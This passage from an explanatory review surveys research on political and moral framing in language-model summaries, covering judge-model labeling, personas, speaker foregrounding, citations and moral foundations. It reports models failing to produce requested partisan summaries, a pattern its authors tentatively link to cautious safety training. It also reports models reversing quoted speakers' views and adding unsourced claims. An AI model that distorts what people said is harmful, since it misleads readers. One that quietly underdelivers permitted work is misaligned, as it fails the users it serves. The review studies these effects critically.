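Kennedy and colleagues tested how models frame articles when assigned a viewpoint. They took equal numbers of left, center and right articles, 1,000 in total, from a collection labeled under the scheme of AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news. The nine models summarized each article four ways (faithful, centrist, left and right), each time in one line of about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine, then labeled every summary as left, center or right. It received only the summary and three labeled examples, not the article.

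The table shows the percentage of summaries whose label matched the side requested in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 4 mini and Qwen 3 14B, three small models with downloadable weights, had similar results and share a row.

| Model | Left prompt | Centrist prompt | Right prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
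| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4 | 95.2 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9 | 95.2 | 32.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 72.4 | 93.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 4 mini, Qwen 3 14B | 11.8 to 24.9 | 89.4 to 91.3 | 6.8 to 9.9 |

When a model was asked for a left or right summary and missed the target, Gemini, the judge, usually labeled the summary center and rarely gave it the opposite label. This is center-defaulting. GPT-5 missed the target in 39.5 percent of the right-wing summaries it was asked to write.

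Every model also did better with the left prompt than with the right one. The gap was 12 points for Grok 4, 28 for GPT-5 and 55 for Ministral 3. Each figure is based on 1,000 summaries, so these differences are too large to be due to chance.

The first stage of the study helps to show how far the labels can be trusted. The same nine models labeled 12,000 full articles, again split equally among left, center and right, so guessing would be correct a third of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the AllSides label for 48 percent of the articles. GPT-5 matched 47.5 percent, and Ministral 3, at 33.5 percent, did no better than guessing. All the commercial models chose center too often.

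Gemini 3 Pro, used as a labeler, had a kappa score of 0.205, which measures agreement beyond what guessing would produce. With three equally common labels, kappa is (accuracy − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3), so Gemini labeled about 47 percent of full articles correctly. Under the faithful prompt, the commercial models' summaries matched the original article's label only 41 to 44 percent of the time. Kennedy and colleagues attribute this to the articles, which are less pointed than summaries written to be partisan. But Gemini's low accuracy casts doubt on the result, because the match rate could hardly have been much higher even if the summaries had preserved the slant perfectly.

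Gemini's tendency to choose the center label probably also raised the scores for the centrist prompt and lowered those for the left and right ones. Some summaries that it labeled center may have had a mild slant. This tendency does not explain the differences between models, because Gemini labeled the summaries from all of them and recognized nearly all of Grok 4's left-wing summaries.

A labeling test is a poor guide to how a model will frame a summary, because recognizing slant and writing it turned out to be different abilities. Grok 4 labeled articles less accurately than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (42.9 percent) but more reliably wrote summaries with the requested slant. Ministral 3 could not tell left-wing articles from right-wing ones better than chance, yet nearly three quarters of the summaries it was asked to slant left did so.

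### Why models default to the center

Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful or controversial output, also makes them prefer cautious centrist language. They point out that xAI, Grok's developer, emphasizes avoiding needless refusals, which would fit Grok 4's results. They did not test this explanation, so their conclusion that safety alignment strongly shapes political framing goes further than their evidence. A proper test would compare versions of one model before and after safety training, because Grok 4 differs from the other models in many ways besides its approach to refusals.

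Safety training also does not by itself explain why right-wing summaries missed more often. General caution should weaken summaries on both sides equally, unless models are trained to treat right-wing language as riskier.

Another explanation is the models' political leanings before they receive any instructions. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models a 70-item political questionnaire, both with no persona and under 12 ideological personas. Without a persona, six of the seven were on the economic left. The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models' answers an average of 52.0 points on scales from 0 to 100, compared with 37.8 for the left-wing one. Yet the models remained farther from the right-wing target (11.5 points) than from the left-wing one (7.9).

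The same could happen with summaries. Suppose a judge places texts on a scale from −100 (far left) to +100 (far right), and labels them left below −40, right above +40, and center in between. If a model's default summary is at −15, a left-wing prompt that shifts it by 30 moves it to −45, which is labeled left. A right-wing prompt that shifts it by 50 moves it only to +35, which is labeled center. The model then gets a lower score for the right-wing prompt, even though that prompt changed the summary more. Whether this happened in the summary experiment depends on where the default summaries were on the scale, and a single label per text is not enough to determine that.

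The questionnaire results do not support this explanation on social questions, where the models moved farther toward the authoritarian persona than toward the libertarian one and ended closer to it. But the results weaken the case for safety training as an explanation. Grok 4.3 moved 28.8 points on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 29.2, so the newer Grok was no easier to steer. The models chose the neutral answer 37.9 percent of the time with no persona and 1.9 percent of the time under the most extreme left-wing economic persona, so they also weren't falling back on neutral answers.

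The prompts may explain that contrast. Bućan and colleagues described each ideology in 70 to 250 words, whereas the summary prompt named a perspective and gave a few examples. Picking an answer from a list is also easier than finding partisan words for someone else's article. Alternatively, summarizing itself may encourage a flat, impersonal style, since the browsers in Xia and colleagues' audit toned down slanted articles without being told to. If so, an instruction to write a partisan summary conflicts with the model's usual summarizing style, and safety training isn't needed to explain why the summaries default to the center.

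Models may not default to the center with other tasks and judges. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had 13 models with downloadable weights summarize groups of left, center and right articles about the same event. Using a smaller classifier trained to recognize political ideology instead of a general-purpose judge model, they found that the summaries underrepresented centrist perspectives and overrepresented partisan ones. In *Fair or Framed?*, seven models wrote news articles from sets of political statements, and neutral content was rare even when the opinions supplied were balanced. Neither study assigned the models a side, so neither directly contradicts the results from the left and right prompts. But they show that a finding of "mostly center" can depend on what the model has to write and which program labels it.

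The commercial models in Kennedy and colleagues' experiment all date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The questionnaire study included Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6, but it has no summaries to compare. Current models may not default to the center as often, and Grok may no longer be the most likely to take a side.

### Separating framing from selection

Even an accurate label doesn't show how a summary became partisan. A judge could reasonably label as left both the left-conditioned wage summary in the first section, which uses plain language but leaves out the job losses, and the version favoring the rise at the start of this section, which includes the job losses but uses loaded language. Gemini labeled 95.3 percent of Grok 4's left-wing summaries as left, but some may have received that label because they dropped facts, some because of their wording, and some because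 they inserted claims that the article never made. The experiment is good evidence that these prompts produce slanted summaries, but weaker evidence about framing in particular.

In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) scored more than 400,000 American news episodes from liberal to conservative and then examined what lay behind the scores. Fox News spent more effort reinforcing Republican views than attacking Democratic ones, while MSNBC and CNN attacked Republicans more than they supported Democrats. A single left-right score would hide that difference. The study did not separate the choice of facts from the wording.

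Researchers could separate the effects of selection and framing by changing one at a time. They would start with a reference summary and a left-conditioned summary of the same article, then write a third text that gives the facts of the left-conditioned summary in neutral wording. The difference in slant between the reference and the third text would come from selection, and the difference between the third text and the left-conditioned summary would come from framing.

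Suppose a judge scores slant from −1 (left) to +1 (right) and gives the reference summary 0, the third text −0.3 and the left-conditioned summary −0.7. Selection then accounts for −0.3 and framing for −0.4. A fourth text, with the reference summary's facts in left-wing wording, shows whether the order of the steps matters. If it scores −0.5, changing the wording before the facts attributes −0.5 to framing and −0.2 to selection. The two results differ because loaded wording adds less slant when the facts already favor one side. Averaging them gives −0.25 for selection and −0.45 for framing, which still add up to −0.7.

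A simpler design gives the model a short list of facts and requires it to use all of them, so any slant has to come from wording or order. The JANUS experiment came close to this, because its models slanted their wording while keeping nearly all the facts. Requiring every fact is a good way to test whether framing occurs, but it cannot measure how much framing matters in ordinary summaries, where a model can also slant a summary by omitting facts.

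Both designs work only if someone can write the neutral version. That is difficult even for a sentence as plain as "About 12,000 workers will get higher pay", which makes the workers its subject and does not mention who pays. Mentioning the employers would make the sentence more complete but also draw attention to the cost.

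## Whose words and which sources come first

A summary can balance its facts, use plain wording and still favor one side by giving one person a better place than another. Suppose the wage article quotes both the cleaner and the restaurant owner, and a model writes this summary:

> "This will cover my rent," says a cleaner. The city council voted 5 to 4 to raise the minimum wage from $15 to $18. A restaurant owner says she will cut hours.

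The summary contains one fact in favor of the rise and one against, so its fact balance is 0. But it foregrounds the cleaner in two of the three possible ways.

| | Cleaner | Restaurant owner |
|---|---|---|
| Space (words about the person or reporting her statement) | 8 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Position (where she first appears) | Sentence 1 of 3 | Sentence 3 of 3 |
| Quotation | Her own words | Paraphrase |

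The three measures can also give different results. A summary might open with five words from the owner and follow with three sentences on the cleaner. Combining the measures into one score would hide this, so it is safer to report them separately.

The two conditioned summaries in the first section each mention only one of these women, so they differ in selection. To study foregrounding separately, a researcher would use only summaries that mention both and check whether the space, position and quotations each woman gets change with the viewpoint. A model may simply follow the order of the source, so the owner should appear before the cleaner in half of the test articles and after her in the other half.

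### The encyclopedia experiment

Saeed and Razniewski tested who and what language models emphasize when given different political personas. GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote encyclopedia articles from memory about the US civil rights movement, Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, and ancient Babylon, which was included as a politically neutral comparison. Each model covered about 1,000 subjects per topic under each of three personas, for a total of about 27,000 articles.

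The instructions for the left-leaning persona were to foreground "structural inequality and marginalized perspectives", and those for the conservative persona were to emphasize "institutional continuity, traditional values, and established social order". The scientific-neutral persona's instructions called for evidence-based writing without advocacy. Because the personas spell out what to emphasize, the experiment shows how models carry out such instructions. A model told only that it is a conservative might emphasize different things.

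For each model and topic, the researchers picked 30 subjects that had an article under all three personas, so they could compare articles by the same model on the same subject. A program counted how often each article used words from 24 fixed lists, such as one of words critical of colonialism. Three models, three topics, three pairs of personas and 24 lists make 648 comparisons. In 37 of them, the difference passed a threshold so strict that chance alone would rarely produce even one such result among all 648.

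The researchers also counted individual names in the civil rights articles, pooling all three models. The table shows some of the largest differences. The gap is the highest number of mentions per 1,000 words under any persona minus the lowest.

| Name | Most common under | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Malcolm (as in Malcolm X) | Left-leaning | 1.42 |
| SNCC (a student civil rights organization) | Left-leaning | 1.08 |
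| Panthers (as in the Black Panthers) | Left-leaning | 0.94 |
| Rustin (the organizer Bayard Rustin) | Left-leaning | 0.83 |
| Lincoln | Conservative | 1.61 |
| Congress | Conservative | 1.34 |
| Kennedy | Conservative | 1.18 |

The articles were mostly 800 to 1,000 words long, so a gap of 1.42 is a little more than one extra mention per article. That is a small change in one article, but across an encyclopedia it could put activists at the center of the story in one version and presidents and lawmakers in the other.

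The evidence is firmer for the conservative half of this pattern. The paper reports significance tests only for whole lists, not for single names. The conservative persona used 1.79 more words per 1,000 from a list of establishment names and terms, including Lincoln, Kennedy and Congress, than the left-leaning persona did, and this difference passed the significance threshold. The main text gives a figure of 1.8 for the left-leaning persona's emphasis on grassroots organizers, but the results table assigns that figure to the establishment list. The list of activist names does not appear among the significant differences of at least 1 word per 1,000.

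In one set of 30 matched pairs on Dutch colonization, critical words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" appeared 5.62 more times per 1,000 words under the left-leaning persona than under the conservative one. The gap was smaller across all the sampled articles on the topic, which averaged 3.5 critical words per 1,000 under the left-leaning persona and 2.1 under the conservative one.

The personas also changed articles on the neutral topic. In one set of matched articles about Babylon, words such as "king", "battle" and "palace" appeared 5.17 more times per 1,000 words under the conservative persona than under the neutral one. An instruction to emphasize the established social order seems to make rulers more prominent even when no modern party has a stake in the topic.

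Saeed and Razniewski conclude that personas mainly affect topics people can disagree about. They support this with two further topics, quantum physics and the Japanese pirate comic *One Piece*, where only six differences passed the threshold. But this test covered two models and two topics instead of three of each, so fewer differences could have passed. Five of the six concerned *One Piece*, and the largest, at 10.3 words per 1,000, was bigger than any on the three main topics. It was measured with a word list that includes "justice", "public" and "movement", which an adventure story about freedom and tyranny will use often. Quantum physics, with one difference, fits the conclusion much better.

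### Headings and the limits of word lists

Giving a subject its own section is another way to emphasize it. To see whether personas changed the sections, the researchers divided the number of headings that two versions of an article shared by the number of distinct headings across both. Scores range from 0 (no shared headings) to 1 (identical headings). When the persona changed, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 to 0.06, so it replaced nearly every heading, while Llama scored 0.77 to 0.98 and kept most of them.

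Llama's three versions of the article had much the same headings, but the text under them differed. The versions shared few three-word phrases, scoring 0.12 to 0.17 on the same kind of scale. A reader who compared only the tables of contents would conclude that the persona had greatly changed GPT-5-mini's articles and barely changed Llama's.

GPT-5-mini's low score may overstate the effect of the persona. The measure treats "Early life" and "Early years" as different headings. Each model also wrote each article only once per persona, so the results don't show how many of GPT-5-mini's headings would change between runs with the same persona.

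Anyone can read the word lists and repeat the count exactly, but the lists are crude. The list of conservative civil rights words includes "king", "reverend" and "nonviolent", so an article about Martin Luther King scores as conservative almost regardless of what it says about him. "SNCC" counts toward the list of activist names, but a model that spells out the name, Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, adds one to the conservative count. "Lincoln" counts whether the article discusses the president or a speech at the Lincoln Memorial.

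Comparing articles on the same subject reduces these problems, because an article about King will use his name under every persona, but a persona could still change how often a model writes "King" instead of "he". The counts are also only a rough measure of the space each person gets. An article could quote Kennedy in its first line and mention Malcolm X six times in a paragraph near the end, and the program would record only that Malcolm X had more mentions.

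The experiment also cannot measure omission, as Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge. The models wrote from memory, so if the conservative version of an article leaves out SNCC, there is no source text to check it against.

### Why accuracy held here but fell in the C-SPAN study

The personas appeared to change whom the models wrote about without making the models less accurate. In Panchagnula and colleagues' C-SPAN study of congressional speeches, however, Llama-3-8B's factual score fell from 4.87 out of 5 with a neutral prompt to about 1.9 with partisan prompts. Much of this difference could come from how the two studies defined accuracy.

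For the encyclopedia, a judge model checked up to ten claims per article against Wikipedia and marked each as supported, contradicted or impossible to settle. Precision is calculated from only the supported and contradicted claims, so it leaves out any claim that Wikipedia doesn't cover. In the C-SPAN study, the judge penalized any detail that wasn't in the transcript, even if it was true.

Suppose a left-wing summary of the wage article adds that rents in the city have doubled in ten years. Precision goes up if Wikipedia confirms this and stays the same if Wikipedia doesn't cover it. A judge using the C-SPAN rule would mark the summary down either way, because the article contains nothing about general rent levels. A model that added only true statements could therefore score well on precision but badly under the C-SPAN rule.

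Precision leaves out the many claims that could not be settled using Wikipedia. The share of such claims differed between personas by as much as 13.5 percentage points, in DeepSeek's articles on Babylon, while precision differed by at most 3.6 points.

| DeepSeek on Babylon | Supported | Contradicted | Unsettled | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative persona | 79.0% | 1.0% | 20.0% | 98.8% |
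| Neutral persona | 63.8% | 2.7% | 33.5% | 95.3% |

The two personas have almost the same precision, but the shares of their claims that Wikipedia confirms differ by 15 points. Politics is unlikely to explain the gap, since the neutral persona had the lower share and the topic was Babylon. The accuracy check did not use the matched subjects, so the neutral articles may have included subjects that Wikipedia covers in less detail. The results show that few claims contradicted Wikipedia under any persona, but they are weaker evidence that a persona leaves accuracy unchanged.

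The charged phrases in the C-SPAN prompts may also have lowered the C-SPAN scores. "Systemic oppression" would usually fit in an encyclopedia article on civil rights, but a debate summary that mentions it may be adding something no speaker raised. The halo effect described earlier is another possible cause of the lower scores.

Checking each added claim in the C-SPAN summaries against both the transcript and outside sources would show how much of the drop came from falsehoods. Even if most additions proved true, they would still mislead readers about what was said in Congress, because a reader who finds a statement about oppression in a summary of a floor speech will assume that the speaker made it.

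### Whom models foreground without a viewpoint

Even without an assigned viewpoint, models give some people more room in summaries than others. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* measured this using 50 European Parliament debates (1,242 speeches) from 2005 and 2006. Five models summarized each debate: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two small models with downloadable weights, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

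Ordinary scores for summaries are poor measures of whether a summary represents a speaker fairly. The researchers illustrate this with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste and Ringo would prefer pastries. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72 on a common similarity measure, while an accurate summary in different words scored only 0.62.

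They therefore had another model write down what each summary attributed to each speaker. A program then compared that reconstruction with the original speech. If the summary ignored a speaker, there was nothing to reconstruct and the score was close to zero. On the doughnut debate, this method scored the accurate paraphrase (0.56) slightly higher than the swapped opinions (0.50).

Speaking order had a stronger effect than language. The Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored those at the end and often left out those in the middle. GPT-5 was the least affected. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect. But the differences between early, middle and late speakers shrank when the models first summarized each speech separately, then drew together the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and only then wrote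 the final summary.

With Phi-4, this improvement revealed a political difference. The model had previously left out so many speakers from every party that the researchers could not compare the parties. Once it covered the whole debate, its summaries favored left-of-center speakers, as the Claude models' summaries did. The models favored these speakers mainly by including more of their speeches, and did not noticeably distort the other parties' speeches more.

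The party comparison adjusted for speaking order but not for language. Speakers of less common languages also fared worse, so a party with many such members could have scored lower for that reason. The finding is good evidence that coverage differed between parties, but weaker evidence that the models responded to the parties' politics.

In an experiment on viewpoints, the order of the source text can affect a summary more than the political viewpoint does. If the conservatives in a debate speak in the middle, a conservative persona may seem to have little effect because the model hardly uses that part of the text.

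### Balanced sources and unbalanced summaries

Order mattered much less when Huang and colleagues asked models to combine several news articles about one event. They tried four orders and found no significant effect on quality or fairness. One likely reason is that their inputs were shorter. Each event had about four articles, with fewer than 5,000 words in total, whereas the parliamentary debates averaged 25 speeches.

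They also gave 13 models equal numbers of left, center and right articles and used a classifier to measure the political leaning of the summaries. With perfect balance, each leaning would have a share of about 0.33. The center's share was only 0.041 to 0.223, depending on the model. The right's share ranged from 0.375 to 0.656 and was highest for the largest Gemma 3 model. Some smaller Qwen models leaned left, with a left share of up to 0.541.

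The classifier labeled the text of the summaries without tracing any of it to an outlet, so these figures don't measure how much space the models gave to center outlets. A sentence taken from a center outlet can get a right-wing label if it reports what a Republican senator said. If the classifier seldom chooses the center label, the center's share will be low even for a summary that gave each outlet a third of the space.

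By contrast, Xia and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it labeled almost all browser summaries of neutral articles neutral, though summarizing one article is easier than combining several. To measure directly how much space a summary gives each outlet, researchers could trace each atomic fact in the summary back to the articles that contain it, as Lai and colleagues did for answers to questions.

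Huang and colleagues tried several prompts designed to reduce bias, including one that gave the model the persona of a fair summarizer. With these prompts, summaries from all three model families mentioned a smaller share of the people, places and organizations named in the articles. A model may become more even-handed in tone partly by writing in general terms, so that fewer specific people appear. In the wage example, "some residents welcomed the rise and others objected" is balanced but mentions neither the cleaner nor the restaurant owner.

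### Quotations that reverse the speaker's view

Quoting someone prominently helps them only if the quotation represents what they think. In *Fair or Framed?*, seven models wrote news articles from ten short political statements, each attributed to an invented person. The number of left-wing statements varied from one to nine. Across 10,850 articles, 33 to 38 percent of the quotations, depending on the model, presented the speaker as holding the opposite political position.

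A comparable error in the wage example would be a summary that opens by wrongly reporting that the restaurant owner welcomes the higher minimum wage. She would be the most prominent person in the summary by space, position and quotation, but her supposed view would support the side she opposes. This would help that side more than leaving her out, because readers expect a restaurant owner to object. Any measure of foregrounding should therefore first check that people said what the summary attributes to them.

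More of the reversals turned a right-wing speaker into a left-wing one than the other way around. The share was 67 percent with a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 52 percent, close to an even split, with GPT-4o. Six of the seven models also quoted more left-wing than right-wing speakers.

The prompt encouraged slant, so these rates do not describe ordinary summarizing. It cast the model as a reporter who "does not strive for neutral coverage" and let it choose its own stance. It required direct quotations to be word for word and paraphrases to be clearly marked, but also allowed the model to "combine, reorder, or rewrite statements to fit your stance". Some of the reversals may have come from models taking this permission too far. The study describes the reversals as distortions that the instructions prohibited, which is true of altered direct quotations but less clear for paraphrases.

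The labels add some uncertainty because GPT-4o judged whether each quotation matched the speaker's position. It agreed almost perfectly with two human raters, but they checked only 150 articles, all about immigration and all written by the same model. The seven models tested, which include GPT-3.5, are also old by now. The experiment is best read as a warning about what can happen when a model has to quote real opinions while arguing for a side. Writing a viewpoint-conditioned summary combines the same two tasks, so researchers who study these summaries should compare every quotation with the source.

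### Which sources a model finds and cites

A chatbot that answers a question from the web puts some sources ahead of others before it writes anything, by choosing what to search for, which pages to read and which to cite. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, tracked these steps in the 18 days before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Every day they asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races, collecting more than 15,750 answers.

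The models searched for different information before answering the question. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers but for the candidates' positions in only 6 percent. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on the candidates' positions. Grok searched for almost everything, including how to vote.

Their citations differed just as much. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news sites, and it almost never cited a government or campaign site. The most-cited news outlet was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than 10 percent of their sources.

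Such choices can make a candidate more prominent without any political intent. A campaign site presents a candidate in the campaign's preferred words, so a voter who relies on GPT may get more of each candidate's own case, while a voter who relies on Claude may learn more about who is ahead. Neither pattern favors a party by itself, but either could in a particular race, for instance if one candidate has a detailed website and the other has almost none.

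The list of outlets a model cites is also weak evidence of slant, because a citation does not show what the model took from the page. Grok's preference for the New York Times surprised the researchers, but Grok could have used the newspaper for a polling figure, a quotation from a Republican or the main argument of its answer.

An outlet's name may influence a model separately from what the outlet published. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models consistently show biases tied to outlets' known political leanings, and examined the effect on news summaries. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports political bias in the citations that models generate and, as its title indicates, traces it more to the outlet than to the article's content. An experimenter can separate the effect of the name from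 that of the content by giving a model the same article twice, once labeled Fox News and once labeled the New York Times, and comparing how much of it the model uses.

Miyazaki and Thompson did not assign the models a viewpoint, and the models in the encyclopedia experiment had no web access, so neither study tested whether an assigned viewpoint changes which web sources a model finds or cites. A researcher could easily extend Miyazaki and Thompson's method to test this by asking each Senate question with a left-wing persona, a right-wing persona and no persona, and recording the searches, the pages read and the citations separately. A conservative persona might lead a model to search for different things, such as a candidate's record on border security. Or the model might run the same searches and find the same pages, but cite the Wall Street Journal instead of the New York Times.

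The comparison would need a baseline, since a model may cite different pages when it answers the same question twice. Suppose two answers with no persona share 60 percent of their sources on average. If a left-wing and a right-wing answer share 55 percent, the personas have changed little. If they share 20 percent, two voters whose chatbots have these personas would read about the same race from largely different sources, and comparing only the wording of their summaries would miss most of the difference.

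## Moral viewpoints in summaries

A viewpoint can be moral rather than political. For example, a user might ask a model to summarize the wage article as someone who cares above all about preventing suffering. Researchers often classify such viewpoints using moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments come from quick intuitions of five basic kinds. In *EMONA*, Lei, Miah and colleagues (2024) define the five kinds roughly as follows.

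| Foundation | What it favors | What it condemns |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Compassion, sensitivity to suffering | Harming others |
| Fairness | Justice, equality | Cheating, discrimination, exploitation |
| Loyalty | Patriotism, sacrifice for the group | Betrayal |
| Authority | Respect for authority and tradition, social order | Subversion |
| Purity | Cleanliness, sanctity | Disgusting or degrading acts |

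*Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) reports four studies in which liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. The finding is that the gap between care and authority is smaller for conservatives than for liberals, not that conservatives put authority above care.

The main objection is that this evidence comes largely from asking people about their own principles. A standard questionnaire asks people how much it matters to their moral judgments whether someone showed disrespect for authority. One respondent may picture a rude child and another a soldier refusing an order, and both may pick the principles that suit their politics. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023) instead asked people in Britain and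 the United States which of two specific wrongs was worse. Liberals and conservatives differed in the predicted direction on care, authority and loyalty, but the differences explained very little. Even people at opposite political extremes ranked the wrongs in much the same order.

The objection weakens research on summaries less than a theory of how people think. Blumenau and Lauderdale accept that people can justify their choices in different moral terms even when their intuitions agree, and summaries are made of that kind of public language. But the objection is a good reason not to treat "conservative" as shorthand for a particular set of moral concerns.

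### Why a moral viewpoint is not a party label

Two conservative writers may both oppose the wage rise, one because people would lose their jobs and the other because some firms are exempt while their competitors would have to pay. The first writer appeals to care and the second to fairness, so they would want different facts in a summary.

The moral framing of a news headline only loosely predicts its outlet's politics. In *Moral Framing and Ideological Bias of News*, Mokhberian, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) scored headlines on the five moral foundations and on general morality, then used a program to predict from the scores whether each headline's outlet leaned liberal or conservative. The program was right for 69 percent of headlines about immigration and 66 percent of those about elections, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

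Moral prompts also shift language models' answers in ways that a left-right label cannot describe. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models questionnaire answers that either endorsed or rejected one moral value, and told each model that these answers described its own morality. The models then took the Political Compass Test, whose two scales run from −10 to 10. The table gives the average difference in scores between endorsing a value and rejecting it.

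| Value | Economic scale (+ is right) | Social scale (+ is authoritarian) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 |

Models told to endorse purity were much more authoritarian than models told to reject it, but their economic positions hardly differed. These gaps probably overstate the effect of a moral viewpoint by itself, because part of each gap comes from the models told to reject the value. For example, a model told to reject care may move far to the right even if endorsing care would barely move it from its default position.

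The evidence is mixed on whether a party label gives a model the matching moral viewpoint. *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) asked older models to explain, as a liberal or a conservative, why an act was moral or immoral in about 50 words. Of 60 comparisons of moral vocabulary, 49 went in the direction moral foundations theory predicts, and the other 11 differences were smaller than one percentage point. But *Political Bias in LLMs* (Münker, 2025) found that models with political personas answered the moral foundations questionnaire inconsistently from one run to the next, and that conservative personas matched real conservatives especially poorly. A model may therefore use a party's moral vocabulary without reflecting its members' moral priorities.

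### The wage article from two moral viewpoints

The summaries in this table are invented, like the earlier ones. They illustrate which four facts a writer might keep from a viewpoint based on care or on fairness.

| Viewpoint | Facts kept | Reason | Fact balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care, with owners and workers equally vulnerable | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Lost jobs, reduced hours and rent all concern hardship | (1 − 2) / (1 + 2) = −0.33 |
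| Care, with workers more vulnerable | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Pay, jobs and rent all concern workers' security | (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = +0.33 |
| Fairness | 1, 2, 6, 7 | Who gets the rise, how soon, and which firms are exempt | (1 − 0) / (1 + 0) = +1 |

The two care-based summaries differ by one fact, yet they lean in opposite directions. Their writers agree that suffering matters but disagree about who is likely to suffer. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues argue from 12 studies that such disagreement usually explains the link between politics and moral judgment better than the five foundations do. According to the University at Buffalo (2026), they found that liberals see minority groups as much more vulnerable than powerful people such as CEOs, while conservatives see the two as equally vulnerable.

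The fairness-based summary has the same fact balance as the left-conditioned one in the first section, but its score comes from only one fact. It is also the only summary of the article to include the exemption for small firms, which counts for neither side. To detect a moral viewpoint, a researcher would have to label each fact by the moral concern it raises as well as the side it helps.

Even "fairness" is ambiguous as an instruction. *Nature Relatedness as an Orientation in Moral Psychology* describes a later version of the theory that splits fairness into equality and proportionality. A writer concerned with equality would keep the exemption in the summary, because workers at small firms miss out on the rise. One concerned with proportionality would ask whether pay matches what people contribute, but the article has no facts about that.

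### How much of an article's moral framing survives

Liscio and colleagues tested whether summaries preserve the moral framing of the source article, without assigning the models a moral viewpoint. Their articles came from the EMONA dataset, for which Lei and colleagues had five annotators mark the events in 400 news articles and decide which ones carried a moral judgment. The annotators decided that 9,613 of the 45,199 events (21 percent) did.

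One pair of articles covers a campaign advertisement by Rick Perry, then governor of Texas. The left-leaning article quotes a gay and lesbian Republican group on equality, which the annotators labeled as fairness. The right-leaning article presents Perry as defending religious faith, which the annotators labeled as purity. Loyalty and purity, with their opposites, account for only 4 percent of the moral labels in EMONA, so results based on the dataset are mainly about care, fairness and authority.

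The researchers set aside 60 articles for testing and had three models, Llama-3-70B, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek R1, summarize each in up to 200 words. They used five prompts and repeated every request five times. The table gives the results for Llama-3-70B, whose summaries they chose for human evaluation.

| Prompt | Moral words kept | Moral divergence | Crowd rating (1–5) | Expert rating (1–5) |
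|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: summarize the article | 5.85 | 0.26 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Direct: also preserve its moral framing | 6.49 | 0.24 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| Self-guided: first list the moral words, then keep them | 7.31 | 0.23 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Classifier-guided: keep moral words that a trained program found | 8.75 | 0.21 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| Annotator-guided: keep the words that people had marked | 10.02 | 0.17 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

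The five prompts ranked in the same order on the first two measures for all three models. Keeping more moral words did not noticeably lower scores on automated tests of summary quality.

The articles contained about 19 different moral words on average, so a summary written from a plain prompt lost more than two thirds of them. Most of that loss comes from compression rather than from models avoiding moral vocabulary. The plain summaries kept about 3.8 moral words per 100, and moral events make up about 3.4 of every 100 words across EMONA as a whole.

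Length also explains part of the classifier's advantage. Classifier-guided summaries averaged 174 words and plain ones 153. Counting per 100 words reduces the lead over the plain prompt from 50 percent to about 32 percent. The plain prompt also told the model it was a news summarizer, while the other four added that it was "a moral expert", which could have encouraged moral language by itself. The direct and classifier-guided prompts both include that role, so the rise from 6.49 to 8.75 words between them is better evidence that the word list helped.

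### Measuring the mix of moral concerns

Moral divergence measures whether the summary has the same mix of moral concerns as the article. It uses ten categories, a positive and a negative one for each foundation. If *p* is a category's share of the article's moral words, *q* its share in the summary and *m* the average of the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*),

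where each sum runs over all ten categories. Identical mixes score 0. Suppose half of an article's moral words concern harm and half concern cheating, and the summary keeps only words about harm. With base-2 logarithms, where the maximum is 1, the divergence is 0.31.

The measure ignores how many moral words a summary keeps. A summary that kept one word about harm and one about cheating would get a perfect score of 0, however many it dropped. Small samples also tend to resemble their source less, so a summary with six moral words will usually diverge more than one with nine, even if both sets are chosen at random. The improvement from 0.26 to 0.21 may therefore be due almost entirely to keeping more words.

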